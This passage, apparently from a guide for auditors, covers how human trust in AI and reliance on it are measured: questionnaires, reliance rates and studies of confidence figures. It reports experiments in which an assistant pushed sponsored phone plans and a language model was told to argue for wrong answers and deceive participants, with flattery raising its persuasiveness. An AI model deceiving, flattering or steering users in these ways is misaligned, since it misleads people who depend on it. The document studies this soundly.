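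### Short forms and single questions

Answering 12 items after every batch of claims would interrupt the reviewers' work, so McGrath and colleagues made a three-item version of the Jian scale for an AI assistant. People rate how much they trust the assistant, how confident they feel in it and how reliable they consider it.

A shorter scale should normally be less reliable, because there are fewer answers over which errors can cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much less:

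new reliability = *n* × α / [1 + (*n* − 1) × α]

Here *n* is the new length divided by the old one. For three items out of 12, *n* is 0.25, and the prediction is 0.235 / 0.295, or about 0.80. McGrath and colleagues found an alpha of 0.97, higher than for the full scale.

The formula assumes that the remaining items are typical of the original ones. These three are not, because McGrath and colleagues chose them largely for having the strongest correlations with the total score and with people's intention to use the system. An alpha of 0.97 for three items implies that they correlate with one another at about 0.92, so they are almost the same question repeated three times. The short form is more consistent but covers less, because it has no items about deception, integrity or harm.

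McGrath and colleagues argue that the short form can still detect a lapse in integrity. In their test, an assistant that had pushed sponsored phone plans scored 2.92, compared with 5.30 for an honest one. But the dishonest assistant had also left its user with a needlessly expensive plan, and people may have marked it down for the bad advice. The result therefore doesn't show that the three items would detect dishonesty that leaves the advice just as good, so an auditor who is worried about a model's sincerity shouldn't rely on them.

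Scores from the full and short versions also aren't interchangeable. In a separate test of performance, people who read about a badly performing assistant averaged 3.45 on the full scale, while another group who read the same description averaged 2.66 on the short one. An auditor who used the full scale for one model and the short one for the next could mistake this difference for a fall in trust.

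The shortest possible questionnaire is a single question. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one typical item from the Jian scale would have a reliability of about 0.57. Its standard error would be √12 times that of the 12-item average, so its margin of error would be about 2.2 points either way. A well-chosen item would do better, but nobody can calculate its internal consistency, because that requires at least two items.

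Averaging many items can also hide a difference on one of them. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies in which a total of 705 participants classified emails or photographs of sparrows. Some received only an AI's answer, while others could also see and change the features on which the AI had based it. Average trust over eight items did not differ significantly between the groups. When the researchers left out people who had never changed a feature, the groups did differ on one item. Those who had changed features agreed less than the answer-only group that the AI could beat a novice human. This happened in both studies, which makes pure chance less likely, but people who chose to change features may have been more critical to begin with.

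A single question is easiest to defend when it asks for something narrow, such as the percentage of new claims that the model will sort correctly. Several varied questions are a safer way to measure a broad attitude such as trust.

### Whether scores last

Alpha uses answers from one sitting, so it can't detect anything that shifts all of a person's answers that day, such as a bad mood or an irritating call from the vendor. Test-retest reliability shows whether people give similar answers when researchers ask them again. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Scharowski and colleagues measured it. Scharowski and colleagues' participants completed the scale twice, but about different systems.

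In a rare exception, Larasati and colleagues had 304 people rate medical AI twice, 30 minutes to an hour apart. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone gives the same score both times, was 0.74. If the Jian scale were equally stable, its standard error in the self-driving car example would be 1.27 × √0.26, or 0.65. The margin of error would be about 1.3 points, twice the figure calculated from alpha.

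A figure of 0.74 is hard to interpret, though. Participants were trying out prototypes, so some may really have changed their minds. Others may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make the scale look more stable than it is. An interval of an hour also gives little evidence of how stable the scale would be over an audit that lasts several weeks.

For longer intervals, the closest comparison is a scale of how critically people use AI. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports that total scores on its 13 items correlated with the first scores at 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two. Individual items were mostly less stable, with intraclass correlations between 0.36 and 0.64 after two weeks, which is another reason for caution about single questions. Habits of critical thinking should change more slowly than trust in a particular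 system, so there is little reason to expect trust scores to be more stable.

Trust should change when someone learns something new about a system, so a useful retest must keep the evidence the same. An auditor could give the reviewers the same file of recommendations and the same questions two weeks later, with no news about the model in between. If their scores moved by a point on average, the original ratings would deserve little weight.

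### Whether the scale measures trust

Researchers usually check a questionnaire's validity in several ways. For content validity, experts judge whether the items cover the concept. For convergent validity, researchers check whether scores correlate with measures that should be related to trust, and for discriminant validity, whether they don't correlate strongly with measures that shouldn't be. For predictive validity, they check whether scores predict a later outcome that trust should influence.

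The Jian scale clearly responds to large differences between systems. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 and 2.06 for the good and bad cars. McGrath and colleagues found similarly large gaps. But few audits compare a competent chatbot with one that gets basic facts wrong, such as the color of the sky. The manager is more likely to be choosing between models that are right 94% and 91% of the time, and these experiments don't show that the scale could detect a difference that small. Average trust was also almost the same for the bad chatbot and the car that endangered a pedestrian, although people rated the car scenario about twice as risky (89 out of 100, compared with 46).

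The evidence for convergent validity is mixed. McGrath and colleagues expected people who generally trust machines, and people who generally trust other people, to have more trust in the AI they read about. Scores correlated with general trust in machines, though weakly in the first experiment (between 0.13 and 0.28 for the three applications), but mostly not with general trust in people. The researchers suggest that trusting people may not carry over to trusting AI. This is plausible, but if a failed prediction can always be blamed on the theory rather than the scale, the test provides little evidence about whether the scale is valid.

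To test predictive validity, McGrath and colleagues asked people whether they would use the application. Models that included the trust score explained at least 70% of the variation in their answers. But participants stated these intentions straight after rating their trust, and an item such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" means nearly the same as "I can trust the system". McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are a poorer test than actual behaviour.

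### A questionnaire for health advice

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) argue in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* that most existing questionnaires are too general and measure perceived trustworthiness instead of trust. An item such as "The system is dependable" describes the system, whereas "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice" describes the person's attitude. TAIGHA has five items on trust and five on distrust, all about one particular piece of advice.

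The language model GPT-4.1 wrote 60 candidate items from the researchers' definitions. Software then removed items that were too similar or didn't group consistently, which left 28. Ten experts rated these for relevance, and the researchers kept the ten highest-rated items. Several items that had passed the automatic checks failed this review, so human judgement was still needed. Thirty laypeople then confirmed that the remaining items were clear.

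For the main test, 385 people in the United Kingdom each read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and looking after the problem at home. They then saw advice from an AI, chose again and completed the questionnaire. A two-factor model fitted their answers well (CFI 0.98, RMSEA 0.07) and clearly better than a one-factor model. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items, 0.93 for the distrust items and 0.95 for all ten items together, so here too a scale with two factors had a high alpha.

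TAIGHA's trust scores correlated at 0.67 with the Jian scale and only weakly with unrelated matters, such as how smoothly the text read. They also correlated at 0.35 with whether people changed their choice to match the AI's advice, compared with 0.24 for the Jian scale. The margins of error overlap too much to show that TAIGHA predicts these changes better.

Kopka and colleagues also made a four-item version of TAIGHA, with two items for trust and two for distrust. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts reliabilities of 0.86 for the trust items and 0.84 for the distrust items, and the observed alphas were 0.88 and 0.84. The formula is much more accurate here than for the short Jian scale because the items within each half of TAIGHA were very similar. Unlike the three-item scale, this version still measures distrust.

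Those similar items include both feelings about the advice and beliefs about its benefits. In this sample, every pair of trust items had a correlation of 0.70 or more. A bias could still shift comfort or confidence alone, so these correlations don't make it safe to merge the two in an audit.

TAIGHA has other limits for auditors. It measures a layperson's reaction to one piece of advice, not an expert's judgement of a whole model. Average answers to the trust items were between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5, which leaves limited room to distinguish high trust from very high trust. The researchers didn't test whether scores stay stable over time or whether the items work the same way for different groups.

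### Other new scales and comparisons between groups

Researchers who write new trust scales don't agree on how many parts trust has. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) reports separate scales for cognitive and affective trust, with alphas of 0.98 and 0.96. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed people in China and the United States and found four factors: affective trust, competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested an 11-item scale designed to have three parts, but benevolence and integrity correlated so strongly (0.97) that the study merged them. The number of parts a study finds depends partly on which items researchers include, because a scale can't detect a part of trust that none of its items measure.

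Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, deliberately measured perceived trustworthiness instead of trust. They asked 752 people in the United Kingdom to rate the language model they used most on eight qualities: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law. The items formed one dimension, with an alpha of 0.90. People may therefore judge all eight qualities from a general impression. Few users can observe how a company stores their data, so someone who finds a chatbot truthful may assume that it also protects privacy. The total is therefore a reasonable summary of how people see a model, but an auditor shouldn't treat the privacy rating as evidence of how well the model protects privacy.

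Comparing trust between groups requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of trust give the same answers in every group. An engineer might think of hackers when reading the Jian item "The system provides security", while a lawyer thinks of financial loss. If the engineers then scored lower, the difference could come from how they read "security". To test for invariance, researchers fit the same factor model to both groups and check whether each item has the same loading and intercept in both. If the intercepts differ, a difference between group averages may not reflect a difference in trust.

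Yankouskaya and colleagues found that their scale was invariant between men and women. Sun and colleagues found the same for gender, but only partial invariance between China and the United States. Such tests are still uncommon, as are retests:

| Study | Scale | Alpha | Retest | Compared with behaviour | Invariance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | Jian, 12 items | 0.94 trust, 0.88 distrust | No | No | No |
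| McGrath and colleagues | Jian, 12 items | 0.94 | No | No, intentions only | No |
| Larasati and colleagues | Medical AI, 16 items | 0.95 | 0.74 within an hour | No | No |
| Kopka and colleagues | TAIGHA, 10 items | 0.94 trust, 0.93 distrust | No | Yes | No |

Invariance can matter even in a randomised experiment, where the groups start out alike. Reviewers who meet a disastrous error early might begin to read "dependable" as "free of disasters" instead of "usually right". Their scores would then fall partly because they understood the question differently. A question about the percentage of correct recommendations is less open to reinterpretation.

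### Whether asking about trust changes reliance

A questionnaire could also change the trust it is supposed to measure. Psychologists call it the "question-behaviour effect" when asking people about something changes what they do afterwards. A reviewer who has just been asked whether she is suspicious of the claims model might check its next recommendations more carefully.

In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested whether the timing or length of a trust questionnaire changes how people work with an AI. They randomly assigned 149 people to answer a short or long questionnaire before the first or second block of a pattern classification task, which participants did with an AI's help. Neither timing nor length affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took.

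This is reassuring, but the experiment was small. With about 75 people on each side of a comparison, it would probably have missed an effect of less than half a standard deviation. It also doesn't show whether asking reviewers about trust affects the verdict they write afterwards, which is a judgement rather than a series of quick decisions. A careful auditor can collect the verdict before the trust ratings.

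Participants' trust scores were only weakly related to how much they relied on the AI. Their reliance matched how accurate the researchers had told them the AI was.

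## Measuring trust by behaviour and checking it against accuracy

The manager could watch what the insurance adjusters do with the claims model's recommendations instead of asking how much they trust it. Nobody would have to interpret a word like "dependable", and an adjuster couldn't overstate how often she opens a file if the software keeps a log. But people follow advice for many reasons besides trust. Unless someone also knows which recommendations were right, the manager can't tell whether the adjusters were wise to follow them.

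### Four measures of reliance

Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and found that the experiments measured reliance differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

When a task calls for a number, researchers can measure how much weight a person gives to the advice. She makes her own estimate, sees the AI's, and then makes a final one:

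weight on advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate)

Suppose an adjuster thinks a repair will take 40 hours, the AI estimates 60, and she settles on 50. The weight is 10 / 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 that she adopted its figure. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis' review prints this fraction upside down, which would give 2 here.)

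A weight of 0.5 might look like half-hearted trust, but it can be exactly right. If the two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight to give the AI is

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

where *s* is the typical size of the adjuster's errors and *t* is the typical size of the AI's. If these are equal, she should give the AI a weight of 0.5. If the AI's errors are typically half as large as hers, she should give it 0.8. Her choice therefore depends on her opinion of her own estimate as well as her opinion of the AI. The measure also becomes erratic when the two estimates are close. An adjuster who starts at 40, sees 41 and settles on 43 after a second look at the photos has a weight of 3.

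For decisions with fixed options, such as paying a claim or sending it to an adjuster, two simpler measures are common:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's / all decisions

switching rate = decisions changed to match the AI's / decisions on which the person first disagreed

The agreement rate includes many cases where the person and the model reached the same answer independently. If an adjuster and the model are each right on 90% of claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of claims even if she never looks at its recommendations (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The switching rate excludes these cases, but researchers can calculate it only if the adjuster commits to an answer before seeing the model's. Disagreements tend to arise on difficult claims, where she is least sure of herself, so a high switching rate may reflect self-doubt more than trust in the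 model.

The delegation rate is the share of decisions that a person hands over to an AI without seeing its output, out of all those she could have handed over. It depends on workload and the consequences of mistakes as well as on trust.

Some questionnaires ask people about their behaviour instead. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, describes a scale by Hou and colleagues that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of AI in problem solving. People's answers to its questions are fairly consistent with one another (alpha of 0.84), but an adjuster who skims files may not remember doing so, or may not want to admit it.

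### Why the trust game suits AI poorly

Economists often measure trust between people with a game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. One player receives $10 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to give back. If the first player sends everything, the stranger receives $30. The stranger could return $15, which would leave both better off, or keep it all. Economists treat the amount the first player sends as a measure of her trust.

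That amount is hard to interpret if an AI replaces the stranger. The AI has no use for $30, so it isn't resisting a temptation when it returns half. The player has to guess what rule the programmer chose and who gets any money the AI keeps. She may send more out of generosity if she thinks that money goes to another participant, or see the game as a lottery if she thinks it goes back to the experimenter. Generosity and a taste for risk also affect what people send to other people, but those games at least include someone who could betray them.

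The game also measures the wrong expectation for most audits. The manager wants to know whether the model will sort claims correctly, and a program that always returns half the money could still be very bad at sorting water damage claims.

A bet on the model's accuracy would be more useful. An auditor could offer a reviewer a choice between $10 if the model's next recommendation is right and a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of winning $10. If she bets on the model, she presumably thinks it is right more than 90% of the time. Her taste for risk should matter little, because both options offer the same prize. But the bet measures only her confidence in the model's accuracy.

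### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

An adjuster who follows excellent advice and one who follows terrible advice can have the same agreement, switching and delegation rates. To tell them apart, researchers need to know when the AI was right and calculate two rates:

acceptance of right advice = right outputs accepted / all right outputs

acceptance of wrong advice = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

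Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. An intervention that makes people more suspicious of all advice could therefore look like a success in many of these studies.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, for example that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. An AI labelled each claim true or false, and participants could open the two documents it had based its answer on. They then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. The AI was right on four of the eight claims. Participants could often tell its right predictions from its wrong ones, but even with the documents available, they used 36% of the wrong predictions,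 compared with 73% of the right ones.

Accepting a wrong answer doesn't prove that the AI misled anyone, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. Two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 deal with this by using only cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both:

relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

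relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a reviewer is wrong and the model right on 20 claims, and she switches to the model's answer on 12 of them, for a score of 0.6. On another 10 claims she is right and the model is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 4, for a score of 0.4. She switched on 60% of the claims in both situations, so it made no difference whether the model was right, though this is easy to miss from the scores alone. Anyone who switches equally often in both situations gets two scores that add up to 1, so only a total above 1 shows that a reviewer can tell when to switch.

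Neither score counts cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. Leaving them out makes sense for studying how advice changes people's minds, but an auditor should worry about these cases because nobody catches the error. They may be common if the model was trained on the adjusters' past decisions and learned to repeat their mistakes.

### When acceptance matches accuracy but judgement is poor

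Suppose the claims model is right on 80 of 100 test claims, and an adjuster accepts 85 of its recommendations. Her acceptance rate is close to the model's accuracy, and the manager might conclude that her trust is well calibrated. The full results tell the manager otherwise:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Rejected | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

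She accepted 87.5% of the right recommendations and 75% of the wrong ones. If she had accepted 85 recommendations at random, about 68 would have been right and 17 wrong, so her checking led her to accept only about two more right ones and two fewer wrong ones. Two thirds of the recommendations she rejected were right.

Each claim has only two options, so rejecting a correct recommendation means making the wrong decision. She decides 75 claims correctly, by accepting 70 correct recommendations and rejecting five wrong ones. The model alone would have decided 80 correctly.

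Another adjuster might also accept 85 recommendations, of which 78 are right and seven are wrong, and end up with 91 correct decisions. Both adjusters have the same acceptance rate, although the first makes the model's results worse and this one makes them much better.

Psychologists have a standard way to separate a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from her general readiness to accept them:

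*d′* = *z*(acceptance of right advice) − *z*(acceptance of wrong advice)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of 0 means an adjuster can't tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. The first adjuster scores 1.15 − 0.67, or about 0.5, and the second scores 1.96 + 0.39, or about 2.3.

These figures are imprecise because the model made only 20 errors. The first adjuster's acceptance rates differ by 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so she may have no ability to spot errors. The problem gets worse as models improve and make fewer errors. If a reviewer accepts six of the 12 errors in the original test of 200 claims, her true rate of accepting errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

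### When an AI displays its own confidence

Many AI systems display a confidence figure with each answer, which could help people decide which answers to accept. These figures are calibrated if answers displayed with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for other levels. But calibration alone doesn't make the figures useful. An AI that is right 70% of the time and displays "70%" beside every answer is calibrated, but its figures don't help people tell which answers are wrong.

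Before the city photo experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues ran a version to test what happens when the AI's confidence figures are wrong. The 126 participants received no feedback and no warning about the figures. The AI was again right 70% of the time, and its displayed confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Only 29% of the group with the underconfident AI and 26% of the group with the overconfident AI noticed that the figures were wrong.

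| Average confidence displayed | AI advice adopted | Trust in the AI's accuracy (1–7) | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 5.0 | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 5.2 | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 5.2 | 7.2 points |

The groups' trust ratings didn't differ significantly, but their behaviour did. People who saw the highest confidence figures adopted the AI's advice far more often than people who saw the lowest, although its answers were equally accurate. An auditor who relied on the trust questionnaire would have missed this difference. One who looked only at behaviour might have concluded that people who saw the highest figures trusted the AI more, when they had mostly responded to the figures themselves.

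In the later version, with feedback and a warning, about three quarters of the people in these two groups described the miscalibration correctly. But their final decisions weren't significantly better than those in the first version. Knowing that the figures are 10 points too high on average doesn't help anyone identify which answers are wrong.

Warren and colleagues' participants also saw a certainty figure with each prediction. The researchers had chosen the claims so that half of the high-certainty predictions and half of the low-certainty ones were wrong. The figure was 73% for a mistaken prediction about tea bags, but only 35% for the correct prediction that a scone can contain a third of a day's calories. The figures were therefore useless for spotting errors, yet participants used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones. They had no way to know the figures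 were uninformative, but their behaviour shows that a number can influence reliance even when it is unrelated to accuracy in the cases at hand.

### How closely trust ratings follow behaviour

Trust ratings and behaviour are related, but not closely. Kopka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between trust in an AI's health advice and changing one's choice to match it. Warren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.425 between trust and how often people used the AI's predictions.

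Squaring these correlations shows that about 12% of the variation in behaviour is associated with differences in trust in the first study, and 18% in the second. Suppose the manager picks an adjuster whose trust score is above the median and bets that she also follows the model more than the median adjuster does. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the manager would win about 61% of such bets with a correlation of 0.35 and 64% with a correlation of 0.425, compared with 50% by chance.

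Even the higher figure may make the questionnaire look better than it is. Warren and colleagues' participants rated their trust after all eight decisions, so someone who had just used most of the AI's predictions may have inferred that they trusted it. Some of the ten items are also almost direct questions about reliance, such as whether the person would feel comfortable acting on the AI's information. Sun (2026), one of the study's authors, reprints the study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and renames the trust scale "subjective reliance".

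Both versions of the study also report puzzling correlations between trust and use of the AI's predictions. Participants had seen one of three kinds of explanation, and the correlation was negative in each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). If these figures were correct, people with more trust would have used the AI less within every group, but more when the groups were combined.

That can happen when groups differ greatly, for example if one group trusted the AI much more than the others and also used it much more often. But these groups barely differed. Sun reports average trust scores between 32.0 and 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and participants used between 52% and 58% of the predictions. Differences this small can't turn three negative correlations into a positive overall correlation of 0.425.

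The three negative figures average −0.29, which is also the correlation the researchers report between trust and use of the evidence documents, so they probably printed the evidence figures in the wrong place. The positive overall correlation also fits the rest of the analysis, where they describe people with more trust as more likely to follow the AI. The thesis and the article cover the same 208 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

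### Correcting for measurement error

Some of the gap between trust and behaviour comes from imprecise measurement. If a questionnaire score and a count of decisions both contain random error, their correlation will be weaker than the one between the trust and the habits of reliance behind them. Psychologists correct for this by dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

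corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of trust score × reliability of behaviour)

Kopka and colleagues' trust items had an alpha of 0.94. Nobody knows the reliability of the behaviour, because each participant made a decision about only one patient. A single decision is like a questionnaire with one item, and might easily have gone the other way on another day or with another patient. If we assume a reliability of 0.50, the corrected correlation is

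0.35 / √(0.94 × 0.50) = 0.35 / 0.686 = 0.51

This result depends heavily on the reliability assumed for behaviour. If that were 0.80, the corrected correlation would be 0.40, and if it were 0.30, the correlation would be 0.66. Alpha also doesn't account for day-to-day changes, so the questionnaire's reliability may be lower than 0.94, which would raise the corrected correlation.

Researchers could avoid much of this guesswork by observing more decisions. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if one decision had a reliability of 0.50, the average of four would have a reliability of 0.80.

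Even a correlation of 0.51 would leave about three quarters of the differences in behaviour unexplained. The correction is useful for studying how trust influences reliance, but it doesn't make a person's questionnaire score any better at predicting their behaviour. A manager predicting which adjusters will over-rely on the model has only their actual scores, which include measurement error, so the uncorrected 0.35 is the relevant figure.

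### Following an adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people adjust how much they rely on an AI according to its record. Participants answered 30 difficult two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

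The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The main result is the switching rate, the share of participants who then switched to its side.

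The table shows the percentage of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Adviser | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | AI | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | AI | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | AI | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | AI | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | AI | 90% | 55% | – |
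| 4 | Yes | Human | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation. They followed the AI more if it had been right before, but 61% still followed it after seeing it get four questions out of four wrong. In the second experiment, another 128 students received no feedback, and the AI's record made no difference.

The researchers had run these two experiments at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. In the third experiment, they randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or just read a message stating the AI's answer. They also changed the fifth question to the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The AI's record again affected how persuasive it was only when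 students received feedback. Without feedback, the AI with the worse record was slightly more persuasive, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The fourth experiment compared AI and human advisers, and all 263 participants, who were American adults, received feedback. The AI's record had a large effect, but the human advisers' record had no clear effect. The human advisers were other participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Their weak arguments may have undone the benefit of a good record, so the result doesn't show that people generally ignore the records of human experts.

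In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation adopted its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. The evidence for this is a little mixed, because a later analysis that compared only conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right found that a good record raised its success at persuading participants from 74% to 90%.

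In the first experiment, students' ratings also differed from their behaviour. At the end, students who had talked to the consistently wrong AI were asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, and their average answer was 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them had followed its advice in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues see this as evidence that people notice an adviser's failings without acting on them.

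There are other reasons for the gap. The students had very little confidence in their own answers to the final question (21% on average), and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Nothing was at stake when they answered, whereas the rating was about real life, where a mistake might matter. Students also gave the rating after learning the answer to the fifth question, so some had just seen the AI fail again. With only 37 students in the group, the true switching rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 77%.

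Even so, following an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four is hard to justify when there are only two options. The adviser disagreed with the student's answer, so a student who expected it to be wrong again should have kept her own. In the third experiment, where students were confident, only 21% followed the consistently wrong AI. Students seem to have compared the AI with themselves, as the delegation rule in an earlier section recommends, but those who doubted their own answers gave the AI's record too little weight.

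The form of the advice also affected behaviour. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students, while a bare statement of the answer persuaded 17%. A switching rate therefore partly measures how persuasive the AI is. Across all four experiments, people were also more likely to switch if the AI's first message flattered them, although the flattery was not randomly assigned. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, though few rated their knowledge as advanced.

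An auditor who measures only behaviour can miss differences that appear in ratings. In the second experiment, students followed all three versions of the AI equally often, but those who had used the consistently right one said it had been wrong less often (3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for each of the others). However, ratings didn't help to explain why the AI was wrong. Students in the first experiment considered honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had instructed the AI to mislead them.

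### Audits without known correct answers

Auditors often don't know the correct answers. Nobody can look up whether a letter to a bereaved customer is tactful enough, and an insurer may never learn that a claim it paid was fraudulent. Raees and Papangelis note that most measures of appropriate reliance come from tasks with a fixed right answer, which generative AI output often lacks. Without correct answers, an auditor can still calculate agreement, switching and delegation rates, but not how often reviewers accept wrong advice.

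Jones and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer's growing trust in a model is weak evidence of its accuracy if she has never found out which outputs were right. Their students couldn't adjust to an AI that was always wrong, so a reviewer would hardly notice a fall from 94% to 88%. The comparison is limited because the students had only a few minutes per question and no documents to consult. A reviewer can create her own feedback by opening the claim file and working out the answer herself, but she gets none on the hundreds of recommendations she approves without checking.

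A little feedback may not help much either, because a few correct outputs are weak evidence that a model is highly accurate. A model that is right 94% of the time will get four claims in a row right about 78% of the time, but one that is right only 80% of the time will still do so about 41% of the time.

Feedback can also be one-sided. An adjuster sees the mistake when the claims model needlessly sends her a valid claim, but probably nobody looks again at a fraudulent claim the model has paid. Adjusters may then conclude that the model is overcautious and trust it most when it pays a claim, which is where its errors are expensive and hidden.

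People can sometimes catch individual errors without feedback. Across Jones and colleagues' combined experiments, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if participants had been 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive if they had been 50% confident. However, students who resisted false claims in the early conversations without feedback were just as willing to follow the AI in the last one. They didn't lower their overall opinion of the AI based on the errors they had resisted. A reviewer who writes down a verdict on every output and counts them doesn't depend on updating her overall opinion in this way, but her verdicts may also be wrong. In these experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

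The best remedy is to establish the correct answer for at least a sample of outputs, but this takes a lot of work when the model is accurate, because errors are rare. If 6% of recommendations are wrong, an auditor has to verify about 830 to find 50 errors. With a smaller sample, she can still estimate the model's accuracy reasonably well, but not how reliably the adjusters catch its mistakes.

Auditors can partly assess reliance without knowing the correct answers. *Beyond AI Literacy* argues that appropriate reliance depends partly on whether people's actions fit the risk of the task. An auditor can use the log to compare how often adjusters open the file on a $200 claim and on a $50,000 claim. If they open both equally rarely, the manager has reason to worry even before anyone knows which recommendations were wrong.

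## How the order and severity of errors change trust

A reviewer checks 14 of the claims model's recommendations and finds one error. If the error is in the last file, she may finish with a worse opinion of the model than if it had been in the first. To decide whether this is a bias, we need to know what she should conclude from the 14 files.

### When order should matter

Suppose the reviewer begins with no idea how accurate the model is and treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the accuracy is fixed at *p* and the results are independent, the probability of 13 right answers and one error in any particular order is

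*p*¹³ × (1 − *p*)

Moving the error from the last file to the first reorders the multiplication without changing the product. By Bayes' rule, her estimate after 14 files should be (13 + 1) / (14 + 2), or 87.5%, wherever the error came. The true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying between about 68% and 98%, and the position of the error gives her no reason to favour either end of that range.

The order of the files does affect the estimate before it reaches 87.5%. If the error is in the first file, the estimate should be 33% after that file and then rise. If the error comes after 13 right answers, the estimate should be 93% just before it and then fall. Two reviewers who see the same files in different orders can therefore rightly disagree until both have finished, which matters for experiments that measure trust partway through.

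The order of errors is informative if the model may be changing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, just before the last file, the vendor installed a faulty update that cut the model's accuracy from 93% to 50%. If the model's recommendation on that file is wrong, the probability of a faulty update rises to about 27%, and the reviewer should expect only 81% of the next recommendations to be right. If the error was on the first file and the last recommendation was right, she should expect 92%.

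Language models can also change within a single conversation, because earlier exchanges influence later answers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this kind of memory can make results measurably dependent on one another, and that more memory increases the dependence. A reviewer who gives the model all 14 claims in one conversation therefore has some reason to consider when an error occurred. One late error is still weak evidence of decline, because a steady model that makes one error in 14 claims has a 1 in 14 chance of making it on the last claim.

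### One error among 14 images

The image classifier experiment by Freel and colleagues is very close to this case. They recruited 364 people online and randomly assigned each to act as a military operator looking for threats or a moderator protecting teenagers from harmful posts. Each person saw 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified, said whether they agreed with each classification, and then learned the correct answer.

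The AI made a single mistake on the first image, the last image or a random one, or made no mistake. The mistake was always a false alarm about something harmless. For half of the groups it was severe and for the other half minor, according to ratings from 117 other people. With two roles, two levels of severity and four timings, there were 16 groups of about 23 people. The table shows their average trust after the last image, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the two roles combined.

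| Severity | Error first | Error at random | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

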